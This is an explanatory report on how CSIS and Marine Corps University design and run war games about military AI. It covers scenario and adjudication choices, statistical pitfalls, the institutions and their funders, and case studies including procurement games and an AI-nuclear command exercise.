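# War games about military AI at CSIS and the Marine Corps University

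## What a war game is, and who runs these

A war game is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in an invented conflict and then face the consequences. The players sit around a map or at a screen, without moving real troops, and afterwards they discuss what happened. *Forging Wargamers* (Bae, 2022) traces the modern form to early nineteenth-century Prussia, where Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son developed the *Kriegsspiel* and the army adopted it widely. The US Navy played war games extensively before the Second World War, and the Pentagon still credits them with helping to prepare for the Pacific campaign. In 2015 the Pentagon began trying to revive the practice as it turned its attention to rivals of comparable strength.

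The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Marine Corps University (MCU) use war games to study how artificial intelligence may affect military competition. CSIS is a think tank in Washington, and MCU, in Quantico, Virginia, educates Marine Corps officers.

Their games share the same basic parts. The *scenario* is the invented situation, including the place, the date, the forces on each side and the events that led to the crisis. The *players* take the roles of commanders or political leaders. They play in *moves*, each a round of decisions followed by its results. War gamers call working out those results *adjudication*. The game ends with a *debrief*, in which the players explain their choices and the organisers ask what surprised them.

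The US military's official definition is looser. It defines a war game as a representation of conflict or competition in an artificial environment, in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. GAO's *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog agency, adopts this definition. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* has nearly the same wording but explicitly requires friction, which the official US version leaves implicit. Something must get in the players' way, such as a live opponent, a shortage of fuel or a misleading intelligence report. Without friction, players will mostly do what they would have done anyway, and the organisers learn little.

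### One move, from briefing to result

In an invented example, two countries, Blue and Red, dispute an island. Blue's garrison there has five days of fuel left, and Red has just declared the surrounding waters closed. Three officers play Blue. A fourth, in another room, is the *red player*, the usual term for whoever plays the adversary. A facilitator gives the Blue team thirty minutes, a map, a one-page briefing, a list of what it commands (a supply ship, a frigate and two drones) and a goal, which is to resupply the garrison without firing first.

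The direct route would take the ship one day but pass within range of Red's coastal radar. The northern route would take three days. Blue's logistics officer wants the direct route, because three days at sea leaves little margin if anything goes wrong. The other two Blue players expect Red to stop the ship on that route. They settle on the northern route and send both drones down the direct one as a decoy. They write their orders on the order sheet, along with their reasoning that Red has few patrols and will chase the drones. The Red player, who can see none of this, sends a patrol boat to the direct route but keeps one aircraft searching in the north.

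The adjudicator lays the two sheets side by side. According to a table in the rules, an aircraft has a 30 percent chance per day of finding a lone ship in that stretch of sea. The adjudicator rolls a ten-sided die, on which a 1, 2 or 3 means the aircraft finds the ship, and gets a 2. The table doesn't cover what the aircraft does next, so the adjudicator asks the red player, who decides to shadow the ship and broadcast its position.

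Blue hears only what it could plausibly know. One day has passed, the ship is two days from the island, the garrison has four days of fuel, and a Red aircraft is circling overhead. In the second move, Blue must decide whether to send the frigate to meet the ship and risk a first shot. In the debrief, the Red player explains that a sensible Blue team would avoid the radar, so Red needed the aircraft to watch the north. The useful product of the game is the record, kept by an analyst who sat with the Blue team, of what Blue assumed about its opponent and where that went wrong. The aircraft's success was partly luck, and with a roll of 7 the same decisions would have led to a very different story.

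The organisers could have settled the same move in other ways. A retired admiral could have judged whether the aircraft would find the ship, or a computer model could have calculated the search. The players could also have argued over the odds until they agreed, as in a "matrix" game. NATO Allied Command Transformation places these methods on a scale from loose discussion to rigid rules. It recommends no single method for every purpose and insists only that players and sponsors find the results credible. Most games mix rules with expert judgement, as this one did when the table didn't cover a situation.

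The example also shows how a war game differs from related methods. An analyst could program the crossing into a computer, give both sides fixed rules of behaviour and run it ten thousand times. The results would give a good estimate of how often the ship gets through under those rules, but they wouldn't show whether officers would think of the decoy or whether an opponent would fall for it. Under NATO's handbook, a run in which an automated system makes the decisions is computer-assisted analysis, and only one with human players is a war game. By that standard, a crisis played out entirely between language models (AI systems trained on text that produce text, such as those behind chatbots) is a simulation, even though its builders often call it a war game.

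In a field exercise, unlike a war game, a real ship sails and a real aircrew looks for it. GAO calls exercises the most realistic way to experiment because they use actual personnel and equipment in the expected surroundings. They usually also test how well people carry out procedures they have already learned, whereas a war game leaves players free to try something unusual. The two can overlap. In a command-post exercise, a real headquarters staff directs forces that exist only in a computer, and the Naval Postgraduate School notes that this would satisfy a definition of a war game by Peter Perla, a leading author in the field.

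### Teaching, exploring and testing

Organisers run games for different reasons, and the reason determines what they can properly conclude. A teaching game is meant to train better officers. The Blue team above might learn to plan for an opponent who anticipates the obvious move, and the instructor would consider the game a success even if nobody outside the room heard about it.

An exploratory game is meant to inform people who didn't play it. A planning office might want to know what could go wrong with resupplying islands, and the players might discover a problem nobody had anticipated, such as that no one had decided who may order a frigate to sail. Playing the game once can be enough to show that a problem is possible, but not how common it is.

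To test whether a new tool changes what people do, the organisers recruit many teams, give them all the same scenario and vary one feature, called the *treatment*. For example, half the Blue teams might receive an AI system that recommends routes. If the organisers assigned the system at random, and the teams that received it choose the direct route much more often than the rest, the system is the likely cause.

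NATO's handbook classes both exploring and testing as "analytic" rather than "learning" games, but is rather sceptical about testing. It warns that no two games are alike and that getting meaningful numbers out of them takes considerable time and money. It also says that games are poor at prediction and should not be used on their own for validation. CSIS is more ambitious. The web page of its Futures Lab, the unit that runs its AI work, advertises an approach to gaming that includes controlled experiments. The lab's director, Benjamin Jensen, also wrote a chapter with Brandon Valeriano on war games as a social science method for Bae's volume. The two positions can be reconciled, because NATO's warning applies most strongly to a single game. With enough teams and random assignment, differences between teams tend to average out, though the organisers usually have to simplify the game a good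 deal to run it that often.

In practice one event often has to do all of this at once, partly because it is hard to gather so many busy people. A Navy logistics game that GAO observed in May 2022 involved more than 200 participants from over 40 organisations. The incentive to combine purposes is stronger at a military school, where the students are experienced officers who are already present and need the practice. Marine Corps Gazette's *Make it Stick* (2021) reports that in 2019 the Marine Corps's commandant, General David Berger, said the "greatest deficiency" in the training and education of its leaders was in practice making decisions against a thinking enemy. Other parts of the service also have concepts they want tried out.

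In 2020, students at MCU's Command and Staff College played in a service-level game that tested parts of Expeditionary Advanced Base Operations, the Marines' concept for fighting from small temporary bases. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Who's Got Game*, the game met the students' academic requirements and contributed to the service's own study of the concept. The Marine Corps has long involved its schools in working out how it will fight. Between the world wars, the Marine Corps Schools worked on amphibious landings as an unsolved problem, and at one point closed the senior course so that the instructors could help write the concepts.

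In an August 2026 article, *The Classroom Is a Battle Lab*, Jensen wants MCU to make this combination permanent. In his "battle lab", a class works on a real or realistic problem, often for an outside sponsor, using a method such as a war game. The students deliver a product that the sponsor can use, and then examine how they reached it. Jensen describes the results fairly cautiously, as hypotheses for larger experiments to refine. He counts sponsor satisfaction as one measure of success, but calls student learning "the decisive measure".

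That ranking is right for a school, but it makes the results harder to use as evidence. A good teacher steps in when a team is about to waste the afternoon, which an experimenter must not do. When students improve from one game to the next, the course has succeeded, but the two games can't be compared fairly unless the organisers planned for the improvement. Who plays also matters, because a class of majors is a reasonable stand-in for a planning staff but a much weaker one for a president's advisers.

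### The institutions

Most American war games begin with a sponsor, an office that has a problem and pays for the game. The sponsor may run the game with its own staff or hire a research centre or contractor, and it receives a report that it can use or ignore. GAO found that no single office oversees all of the Pentagon's games, and that they usually take place in secure facilities because they are classified. CSIS's published games are therefore unusually valuable to outsiders, who can read how they worked.

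At CSIS, the Futures Lab runs these games. It combines war games with statistics, forecasting and AI tools to study subjects from major war to migration. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict* divides the lab's AI research into three lines: how AI changes military staffs and institutions, how to measure whether AI systems are reliable enough for national security work, and how AI might help mediators and diplomats. The second line includes checking whether a model recommends force too early or misreads an adversary's intentions.

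Several bodies at MCU do this work. The School of Advanced Warfighting teaches mid-career officers to plan campaigns, and its students have worked on problems for US Africa Command and built AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over several steps) to analyse future fleets. The Brute Krulak Center for Innovation & Future Warfare dates from 2016 and promotes war gaming across the university. MCU also has a wargaming directorate, which runs online games and tournaments, but it is hard to tell how separate it is from the center. Marine Corps University's *Road to the Commandant's Cup* names Tim Barrick, a retired Marine colonel, as wargaming director, while Marine Corps University lists him as director of the Krulak Center and gives the directorate's email address as the center's contact. Barrick was also lead designer of the Operational Wargame System, a set of rules so detailed that it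 can take weeks to master, according to NATO.

MCU is separate from the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, which runs the service's official games. Both are in Quantico, and Barrick used to direct war gaming at the laboratory. The laboratory's *Wargaming Division* describes an annual series called Expeditionary Warrior, which includes the other services and foreign partners, and reports 31 games since 2019 in support of Force Design, the redesign of the Marine Corps for future wars. The division formally reports its results to inform decisions about doctrine, technology and further experiments. Class games at MCU, even those that use the same maps, have no such formal role.

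The new General Robert B. Neller Center for Wargaming and Analysis stands on MCU's campus, but the laboratory operates it, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Naming of the Marine Corps Wargaming and Analysis Center* (2023). The building covers about 100,000 square feet. In 2017, officials expected it to allow 20 games a year, two of them with 250 participants, according to Marine Corps Times' *New Marine center aims for immersive realistic approach to wargaming* (2024). The laboratory intends to build AI and computer modelling into the games there and hopes for a more "predictive" capability, though NATO's handbook warns that war games by themselves do not offer one.

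Jensen is the main link between CSIS and MCU. CSIS lists him as director of the Futures Lab, and he also holds MCU's Frank E. Petersen Chair for Emerging Technology and a professorship at the School of Advanced Warfighting. He is a colonel in the US Army Reserve and executive director of the National Commission on the Future of the Navy. Students at his school are analysing alternative fleets for the commission, so he works for both the school and the project's sponsor. The overlap explains why CSIS and MCU share ideas and methods so easily, and it makes agreement between them weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected institutions.

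In *The Next School of War*, Tracy and Jensen (2026) describe a shift at MCU towards a classified curriculum, with both classified and unclassified war games. Brigadier General Matthew Tracy is the university's president. He and Jensen argue that officers cannot learn modern warfare from public material alone, which seems plausible. But some of the resulting games will be closed to anyone without a clearance, so it is uncertain how much of the university's work outsiders will be able to check.

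CSIS publishes a list of the Futures Lab's funders, without amounts:

- **US government:** the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research on new military technology; the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction; and the US Agency for International Development.
- **Arms makers:** General Atomics and Lockheed Martin.
- **Technology companies:** Meta and Scale AI.
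- **Others:** the United Nations' International Organization for Migration, the Carnegie Corporation of New York (a charitable foundation) and Gray Space Strategies.

Scale AI is also a partner in the research and helps fund it. The lab uses the company's Donovan platform to adapt language models for work on international security, including strategic-level war games and decision support. The company therefore has a commercial interest in whether governments trust such tools.

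## How a game about military AI is designed

A sponsor usually brings a question too broad to answer with a game, such as "how will AI change air defence?" At the Naval Postgraduate School, student teams have eleven weeks to build a game for a real military sponsor. In Bae's volume, Jeff Appleget and Robert Burks explain that a team first breaks the sponsor's issues into smaller "essential questions". The team can answer some of these through research beforehand, and it builds the game around the ones that need players.

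The designer's most important choice at this stage is whether to ask how a force would fight or how well it would fight. Appleget and Burks use war games for the first question and computer simulations for the second. Engineers with test data can therefore estimate how many more missiles an AI system would stop, while a designer can use a game to find out whether commanders who trusted that system would leave aircraft parked in the open. A sponsor will probably want both answers, so the designer has to be clear about which one the game can provide.

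The designer also has to write down the game's assumptions. New technology often comes without data from real operations, so the team may have to assume that test results are a reasonable substitute. Appleget and Burks want the sponsor to accept the final list of assumptions, so that nobody has "assumed away" something the sponsor wanted to examine. An easy mistake with AI would be to write rules that guarantee the system works, so that the players never have to cope with its failure.

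In *Then What?*, Robert Rubel, a former chair of the Naval War College's war gaming department, explains that a single game covering everything from a platoon to a cabinet would take too many players and too much time and money. Designers therefore normally pick one level of war to play. In a game about AI, the choice of level changes the subject almost completely, since software that finds targets for an infantry company has little in common with software that advises a president.

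### Four ways to put AI into a game

When the Naval War College explored aircraft carriers in war games between the world wars, its designers could add a piece to the board and give it a range and a chance of hitting. AI is harder to represent. *Simulating A Super Brain* (2019), an article on the defence news site Breaking Defense, describes an Army War College workshop at which about two dozen officers and civilian experts tried to work out how people could simulate something whose main advantage is supposed to be thinking of strategies that people can't. Designers have four options, each suited to different questions.

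The simplest way to include AI in a war game is to make it a fact about the rival. The players read in their briefing that the other side relies heavily on AI, or that nobody knows how much it does, and nothing else changes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used this method in a game between the fictional Green State and Purple State. This method can show how beliefs about a rival's AI affect people's decisions, but not how well the AI works, because the game doesn't contain any.

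A designer can instead represent AI by changing the combat odds or the rules for the units that have it. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues did this for the research organisation RAND in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated combat vehicles, autonomous vehicles, and vehicles with AI that gave their crews a better picture of their surroundings. Participants played a small ground battle between US and Russian forces once without the new systems and once with them. They used the robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often as bait.

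The use as bait is a real finding because the players came up with it. Tarraf and colleagues also report that an enemy could easily exploit weaknesses in the remotely steered vehicles. This is less informative because the rules already made such systems vulnerable to countermeasures like jamming. A game like this can show how commanders would use a system if it performed as the designer assumes, and which of its limits would bother them, but it can't confirm that the system would perform that way.

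The third option is to give the players AI as a tool. If they get working software, the organisers can see whether they consult it, believe it or catch its mistakes. If the software doesn't exist yet, the organisers can imitate it. The Army War College workshop came up with many ways to do this without new technology, according to Breaking Defense. The side with the "AI" can have more time for each turn, or more players to think of options. The umpire can show that side where the pieces are now, and show its opponent where they were a turn ago. Its orders can take effect at once, while the other side's take a turn or two to arrive. The organisers can also seat one team in a single room and separate the other team's commanders, who then have to send all their messages through the umpire.

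These tricks help show what officers would do with more time or fresher information. But they all favour the same side, so that side should usually do better, and they leave out the faults of real software. A human helper given extra time won't report a ship that doesn't exist, as software might. The omission is more worrying because the workshop's participants hoped a game would interest Army leaders in a larger AI effort. "Once they see it, the money will follow," one of them said.

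Finally, AI can be a player, making its own decisions. A model player can stand in for a human adversary or for a future AI commander, and the designer needs to decide which. The result depends on how closely today's model resembles the human or future AI it represents. Either way, the game can show how a particular system plays under particular rules, and how people respond to it. Workshop participants suggested building the game's software so that organisers could add newer AI systems as they appeared, which would at least let them compare systems in the same game.

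A designer can combine these methods, but then cannot separate their effects. If one group of teams gets a better air defence and also reads that its rival has advanced AI, nobody can tell which of the two changed its behaviour.

### Where the story starts

The most important feature of a scenario is how close to war the players are when they make their first decision.

Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Dan Tadross think designers routinely start their games too close to war. In CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, they describe research teams spending countless hours choosing the worst terrain and the most frightening version of the enemy, so that "all roads lead to war". In their example, a game opens with China's leaders committed to war and fully mobilised, while US forces are out of position and American politicians are divided. China then always wins, and the players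 learn little about other ways the crisis could have gone. New technology looks like a way to avoid defeat in such a game, so a game about AI that starts there is likely to lead to the conclusion that the United States badly needs more AI.

They attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. That is probably part of the reason, but there is also a practical one. Rubel notes that players at the strategic level have been reluctant to start hostilities on their own, at least when Americans play the enemy. A sponsor who has paid for three days of simulated combat can't let the players avoid it by negotiating on the first morning, so the designer starts the war for them. This is fine for studying how to fight, but a game that begins with a war can't show whether AI makes war more likely.

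The remedy that CSIS proposes is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and see which strategies do well across them. In one version, the rival might be fully mobilised. In another, it might be bluffing, and in a third, the crisis might begin with a collision that neither side wanted. If the teams with AI do better from all of these starting points, the result is less likely to be an accident of one story. Jensen, Atalan and Tadross expect language models and image generators to make this affordable. They put the cost of a typical government game at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and argue that the same money could pay for several shorter games. (Tadross worked for Scale AI, one of the lab's funders.)

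Experienced players are scarce, even if new scenarios are easy to write. Suppose a designer has 30 players and wants to compare those who have an AI tool with those who don't. With one scenario, each group has 15 players, while dividing them among five scenarios leaves only three per group in each. The designer can still make a useful overall comparison by pooling all 30, provided that each scenario appears equally often in both groups. But three players per group are far too few to show whether the tool mattered more in one kind of crisis than in another, and finding that out is a large part of the reason for varying the starting scenario.

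Scenarios written by language models may also be less varied than they appear. A model that has learned what a crisis looks like from published war games could write twenty scenarios that escalate to war in the same way, with only the names changed, so a person who knows the subject has to check them. If six of ten starting points lead to war, the 60 percent reflects which starting points the designer chose and is not a forecast.

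### Invented countries or real ones

Jensen and Valeriano set Green State against Purple State in an earlier game about cyber operations, which had 400 participants. In Bae's volume, they explain that invented states help keep players' existing views about international relations out of the results. The later game about AI reused the two states for the same reason, although CSIS accepts that this only reduces the problem.

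Evidence from surveys is mildly reassuring about using either real or invented countries. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated three well-known political science experiments while varying how concrete they were. They found little sign that it mattered whether the actors were real or invented, except in testing how people respond to endorsements, where famous real names had stronger effects. But invented or unnamed countries don't fully keep real ones out of people's minds. In *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments*, about 20 percent of respondents in Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine thought of a specific country despite encouragement not to.

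The share is probably higher in a war game, where the players have hours to think and may work on China for a living. An American officer who reads about a nuclear-armed rival in a maritime dispute with a small treaty ally will most likely think of China and the Philippines. Another player might think of Russia. Each fills the gaps in the briefing with different assumptions, which the organisers don't know unless they ask in the debrief.

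Invented countries are still the better choice for testing one feature, such as a rival's level of AI, because the designer can make two countries that differ only in that feature, which no two real countries do. Real countries are necessary when the answer depends on distances, the number of usable airfields or how many missiles each side has, as it does in nearly any study of a military campaign. With enough players, a designer could use real country names for half of each group and invented names for the other half. If AI had the same effect under both, the choice of names would matter much less.

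### Who plays and what they may do

The biggest decision about roles is how to play the adversary. Appleget and Burks say that the enemy is typically hard to play well in games across the Pentagon. Rubel identifies a less obvious problem, which is that Red is usually a small team in one room, so its members can agree on a strategy and carry it out without sending any messages. Blue often has several levels of command in separate rooms, with communications between them, so that its players experience some of the confusion of a real headquarters.

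This seriously distorts a game about AI, because faster coordination is one of the main benefits armed forces expect from AI. Four Red players around a table already have that benefit. If the designer gives Red an AI system for coordinating its forces, Red will play much as it did before, and the game may make the system look useless to Red and valuable to Blue. Splitting Red into separate rooms would help, but it requires more people who know the adversary's forces and doctrine, and Rubel doubts there are enough. He also thinks American intelligence can't normally supply the information designers would need to imitate the inner workings of a foreign command.

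Some designers avoid the problem with a *1.5-sided game*, in which people play one side and the other side's moves are scripted in advance. Every team then faces the same pressure, which makes their choices easier to compare. However, the scripted side can't adapt to what a team does. A team could blind all of Red's sensors and still face the attack scripted for the next move.

Designers also disagree about who should play Blue. Jenny Oberholtzer and her co-authors argue that players who don't resemble real decision-makers can produce statistically significant results that are irrelevant to policy. Valeriano and Jensen, in Bae's volume, reply that elites are often overconfident and that it isn't clear they decide better than the general public. Their reply concerns how well elites decide, but a game meant to predict what senior officials would do needs players who resemble them, even if those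 officials decide poorly.

Players can write their own orders or pick from a list. Writing their own lets a team try something the designer didn't think of, but the organisers then have to decide whether "harass the patrol boats" and "shadow them closely" count as the same choice. A list makes the choices easy to count. The list in CSIS's game had 24 options, six each for diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure, and players picked three in the first round.

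The mix of options on the list affects the result more than any other feature of the list. A player who picked three of those 24 options at random would choose from at least two of the four categories 96 percent of the time. Mixed responses from such a list are therefore weak evidence that people prefer a balanced strategy. Missing options also affect the result. If players can't order a check of their own AI system, the game will never show that they distrusted it.

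### The battle network as a set of targets

Designers can turn "attack the enemy's AI" into an order that players can carry out by using the idea of a *battle network*, meaning the linked sensors, data processing, communications, decision-makers and weapons through which a force fights. CSIS's *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, by Todd Harrison, divides a battle network into five elements, and the lab's later AI game uses them as layers that players can target.

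If, for example, Red is hunting a Blue supply ship, Red's radar aircraft and satellites make up the sensing layer. Blue can hide from them or send out decoys, and it has a good chance of locating the radars because they give off energy that it can detect. The processing layer turns the raw data into usable information. AI may do most of this processing, such as picking out one supply ship among hundreds of fishing boats. The software can run on the sensor itself, in a distant data centre or on equipment near the front. Cutting the long-distance links would put the data centre out of reach, but software on the aircraft would keep running.

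The communicating layer carries the ship's position to the people who need it. An enemy can jam or intercept radio, while a narrow laser beam is much harder to interfere with but works less well in bad weather. At the decision layer, a commander chooses what to do, perhaps from a ranked list that an AI system has prepared. Harrison notes that this can be the slowest part of the network, and that some close-range missile defences already have to work too fast for a person to approve each shot. Blue might feed this layer false or confusing reports. The last layer contains the *effectors*, such as missiles, jammers and cyberattacks, which AI might help match to targets. Blue can shoot down the missile or sink the boat that carries it.

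Players who must name the layer they are attacking also have to state the attack's purpose. Jamming a link might delay Red by an hour, whereas sinking the missile boat removes a weapon and kills its crew. The adjudicator can give each attack a different consequence in the next move, and the analyst can compare which layers the teams prefer.

The five-layer scheme simplifies a good deal. Real equipment often belongs to more than one layer, as with a radar aircraft that also carries computers and analysts. CSIS also argues that future networks should send data around damaged parts and split into smaller networks when necessary. A game that treats the layers as a single chain that breaks at the first hit will exaggerate how easily an attacker can stop such a network. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the network differently and includes a part for sustainment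 and regeneration (CNAS, 2020), which the five layers lack. Players who can target only those five layers cannot discover that cutting off the fuel for an AI system's generator may be the easiest way to disable it.

### What each side knows

Players act on what the organisers tell them, so small differences in a briefing can matter a great deal. In a game about AI, what players know about the system's reliability usually matters most. If the organisers tell them that its advice is right 80 percent of the time, they can work out when to follow it. A real commander would rarely have such a number, and certainly not for the rival's system. A designer who wants to study trust should let players learn the error rate through experience, even though that takes more moves.

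A long briefing can also obscure the effect of AI. Brutger and colleagues found that adding background detail made the effects of their treatments smaller, apparently because people were less able to remember the treatment. One sentence about a rival's AI can easily get lost in a long packet of maps and force lists. A finding that AI made no difference would then mean only that the players had forgotten about it, which the organisers can check by asking them afterwards what was in the packet. A sparse briefing makes it easier to see whether AI has any effect at all, but a rich one gives a fairer idea of how much AI matters beside everything else a commander has to consider.

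### Deciding what happens

Rubel distinguishes three ways to include something in a game. The organisers can simulate it, for example by putting commanders in separate rooms with real communications. They can represent it with a rule, as in a board game he used for teaching, in which players used a limited number of command points to move their pieces. Or they can have experts talk it through, as the Naval War College did when it brought in cyber specialists to advise the umpires. Rubel calls rules "at best impressionistic", and expert discussion leaves little that another team could repeat.

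Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, warns that common adjudication methods become unreliable when a game explores new problems with little experience or data to draw on. One cause, he argues, is that people see adjudicators as impartial controllers when they are actually the dominant players. He was writing about subjects such as information warfare and regional nuclear conflict, but military AI fits the description at least as well.

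A calculation shows how much power the adjudicator has. Suppose Red fires 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and the rules give Blue a 50 percent chance of stopping each one. (A scripted strike in the Green State game used the same numbers.) On average, 20 get through. If the adjudicator rolls for each missile separately, the standard deviation, or typical spread around that average, is the square root of 40 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is about 3. Between 14 and 26 missiles will then get through in about 96 percent of games.

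Now the designer assumes that AI raises the chance of stopping each missile from 50 to 70 percent. The average number of missiles that get through falls to 12. Under the old rule, 12 or fewer would get through by luck in only about one game in 120. The players haven't done anything differently, so the improvement comes entirely from the designer's assumption.

The assumption then affects the rest of the game. Suppose 15 hits close the airfield. Under the first rule it closes 96 percent of the time, and under the second about 20 percent. Teams with AI will usually begin the next move with working aircraft, and teams without it will usually begin with none. The two groups will therefore make different decisions and give sincere reasons for them in the debrief. An analyst could easily report that AI allowed commanders to take the offensive, even though the evidence for this comes from one number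 in a table.

That number also depends on the assumption that each missile's chance of getting through is independent of the others. An AI system's failures can be linked, because a disguise that fools the software once may fool it 40 times in a row. For example, a defence might stop 80 percent of missiles in five attacks out of six, but only 20 percent in the sixth, when the disguise works. It would still stop 70 percent overall, and an average of 12 missiles out of 40 would get through, but when the disguise works the average would be 32. A careful commander would probably prepare quite differently for this defence than for a steady one, but a table that contains only the overall average gives players no reason to do so.

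The designer has to choose a number, but can find out how much depends on it. In this example, the airfield stays open more often than not once the defence stops about 64 percent of the missiles. Engineers can then consider whether the real system is likely to do better or worse than that, which is much easier than justifying an estimate of exactly 70 percent. The organisers can also run the game with several values and see whether the players' decisions change. If the players disperse their aircraft at both 50 and 70 percent, the disputed number hardly matters for that decision.

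### What the organisers record

The Naval Postgraduate School's teams draft their plan for collecting data before they build the game, because a designer who waits may find that nobody recorded the important information. The plan has to define what counts as a result, which could be who won, what the players chose or why they chose it. In the missile example, who won mostly reflects the designer's assumption. The players' choices are more useful, although Downes-Martin also blames unreliable results on making players' decisions the main output of a game. His warning makes sense here, since players who still have an airfield will decide differently from players who have lost theirs. The players' reasons are the hardest to collect, but they show whether AI influenced a decision.

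The timing of the questions also affects the record. If eight players discuss a crisis before filling in their forms, their answers will partly repeat the views of whoever argued best, and the analyst will have closer to one observation than to eight. Organisers can avoid this by asking each player privately before the discussion. They can ask again afterwards to see how much the answers changed.

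In Bae's volume, Valeriano and Jensen suggest that a sample of around 1,000 will generally produce statistically significant results, meaning differences that would be unlikely to arise by chance alone. The number needed depends on the size of the effect the designer wants to detect. If AI shifts players' choices by as much as those choices normally vary from person to person, about 17 players in each of two groups give a four-in-five chance of detecting the shift. If the shift is a fifth of that size, each group needs about 400 players for the same chance. Few organisers can gather that many experienced officers, and finding no effect in a small game usually rules out only a large one.

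Finally, other people need enough detail to repeat the game. According to CSIS, a typical report gives the scenario, roles and rules, then a turn-by-turn account of the game, with little about methods. Jensen, Atalan and Tadross want designers to keep an inventory of their prompts and label their data consistently when they use language models. For a game about AI, the most useful addition might be a one-page table listing every number the designer gave the AI system and its source.

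## Tabletop exercises and repeated campaign games

Most war games have no control group, a set of teams that play the same game without the feature under study. Nearly all *tabletop exercises*, which people play mainly by discussion and with few formal rules, lack one. So do most *campaign games*, which follow a military campaign on a map and have rules for movement and combat. Organisers can still run such a game more than once, and what they learn from the extra runs depends on what they change each time.

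### Buying an army for 2035

In July 2019, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and MCU each hosted a game about spending money on new weapons. *Competitive Strategy Insights from Wargames* (Jensen, Watts and colleagues, 2020) describes the two events, which supported US Army Futures Command, the headquarters that plans the Army's future equipment. Officers, policy experts, technologists and economists formed three US teams at the Atlantic Council, and students from the School of Advanced Warfighting formed four at MCU. Each event also had a China team and a Russia team.

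The teams made two moves, one for 2025–2030 and one for 2030–2035. In each, they placed tokens on a board to show where their research money would go. The board listed priorities such as long-range missiles, new helicopters and air defence, along with related technologies such as AI. To imitate a real bureaucracy, the game let a team shift only 10 percent of its expected research budget. The team then had to explain what advantage it expected and how the spending would produce it. Experts compared the plans and commented on their likely effects, but no battle was played out.

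One US team at the Atlantic Council wanted to stop Russia at the borders of the Baltic states with cheap weapons, including improvised bombs, fully autonomous drones and hidden cruise missiles. A second tried to connect the Army's existing weapons into a network that could act faster than people can think. It paid for AI, cyber capabilities and command systems, and in the second move shifted $2.5 billion from operations and maintenance to data infrastructure. The third team bought long-range missiles and AI, and shrank the Army to pay for better-trained specialists.

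The MCU teams gave more weight to working with allies. One put 80 percent of its investment into making US and allied systems compatible and the rest into networks. Another put two thirds into cyber capabilities and one third into cooperation between the US services. The third team bought sensors, air defence and AI for a US-led alliance. The fourth concentrated on new helicopters and bought little AI separately because it expected the helicopters to include AI.

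At the Atlantic Council, by contrast, the experts were surprised that no US team had invested directly in compatibility with allies in the first move. Serving officers may care more about compatibility because they have had to make it work. But the organisers had also run the game once and heard the experts' criticism before they came to MCU. The two events differed in several ways, and two events are too few to tell which difference mattered.

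The same problem affects an episode at MCU in which the Russia team, with the organisers' permission, presented a false plan in the first move. The plan put three quarters of the team's money into bombers, ship-based ballistic missiles and defences to keep US forces at a distance. In the second move the team revealed that it had instead bought disinformation, counter-drone weapons and other cheap means of disruption, as well as hypersonic missiles. It believed the trick had worked, because the US teams were buying expensive systems that might never perform as hoped. Two US teams did plan around their rivals' nuclear spending, some of which was fictitious. But US teams had also bought expensive systems before they saw the false plan, and so had teams at the Atlantic Council, where the Russia team hadn't lied.

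Jensen and colleagues did not expect the China and Russia teams to respond to American technology so indirectly, by paying for proxy forces, propaganda, cyber operations and China's overseas infrastructure programme, the Belt and Road Initiative. But the roles made this much more likely, because the US teams could plan only for the Army, while the China and Russia teams planned for whole countries. Players at the Atlantic Council also remarked that the US response was technological rather than strategic, which is not very surprising because the teams had a board full of technologies.

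The Russia players feared long-range American missiles because they assumed that the United States could use them against Russia's nuclear forces, so they wanted to destroy the missiles early in a crisis. The US teams had bought the missiles to deter a war. As far as the published account shows, no rule required the Russia players to see the missiles as a nuclear threat, and their reasoning makes sense outside the game. The danger of an early attack is therefore worth studying, even though other players might have been less alarmed.

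The evidence on AI is thinner. The experts warned that faster decisions could make a crisis less stable, and that governments might use force more readily if machines fought only other machines. Both worries are sensible, but the game had no crisis to test them. A team could buy a network that acted faster than human thought and never see it make a mistake. At the end of the first event, the US, China and Russia teams were all content with how they had done. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that tougher adjudication might have exposed weaknesses in the plans, and that the game lacked direct friction between the rivals.

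### Advice from people and machines

The Institute for Security and Technology, a West Coast think tank, held a tabletop exercise as part of a project for the US State Department. The subject was nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of an attack, connect leaders and carry launch orders. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise, in which players acted as national security advisers in a crisis involving four fictional countries.

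The exercise added AI in stages. The players first considered whether to bring AI into the nuclear system, then responded to a rival trying to match or outdo them. In the next round, AI combined data from several sources. That data then fed a decision-support tool, which an adversary attacked. In the last round, the tool also helped choose targets. This order is useful because players who accept each small step can end up relying on a system they would have rejected at the start.

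Players expressed more confidence in human advice than in machine advice. Some argued that decision-makers have learned how much to doubt a human source but not an algorithm. Others replied that people probably overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence reports. Wehsener and colleagues leave the size of the gap in confidence for further study. An organiser could measure it by giving two groups the same advice, telling one that it came from an analyst and the other that it came from a machine.

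The players' distrust also depended on the task. They had few problems with a tool for reducing casualties, but a tool for analysing the risk of escalation was far more controversial. Despite their doubts, they were willing to leave AI systems running during a crisis, partly to collect better data on the systems' accuracy. But a warning from such a system can influence people who have agreed not to rely on it. A later exercise could test this by looking at what players do after a warning, since their stated confidence in the system may not predict how they act.

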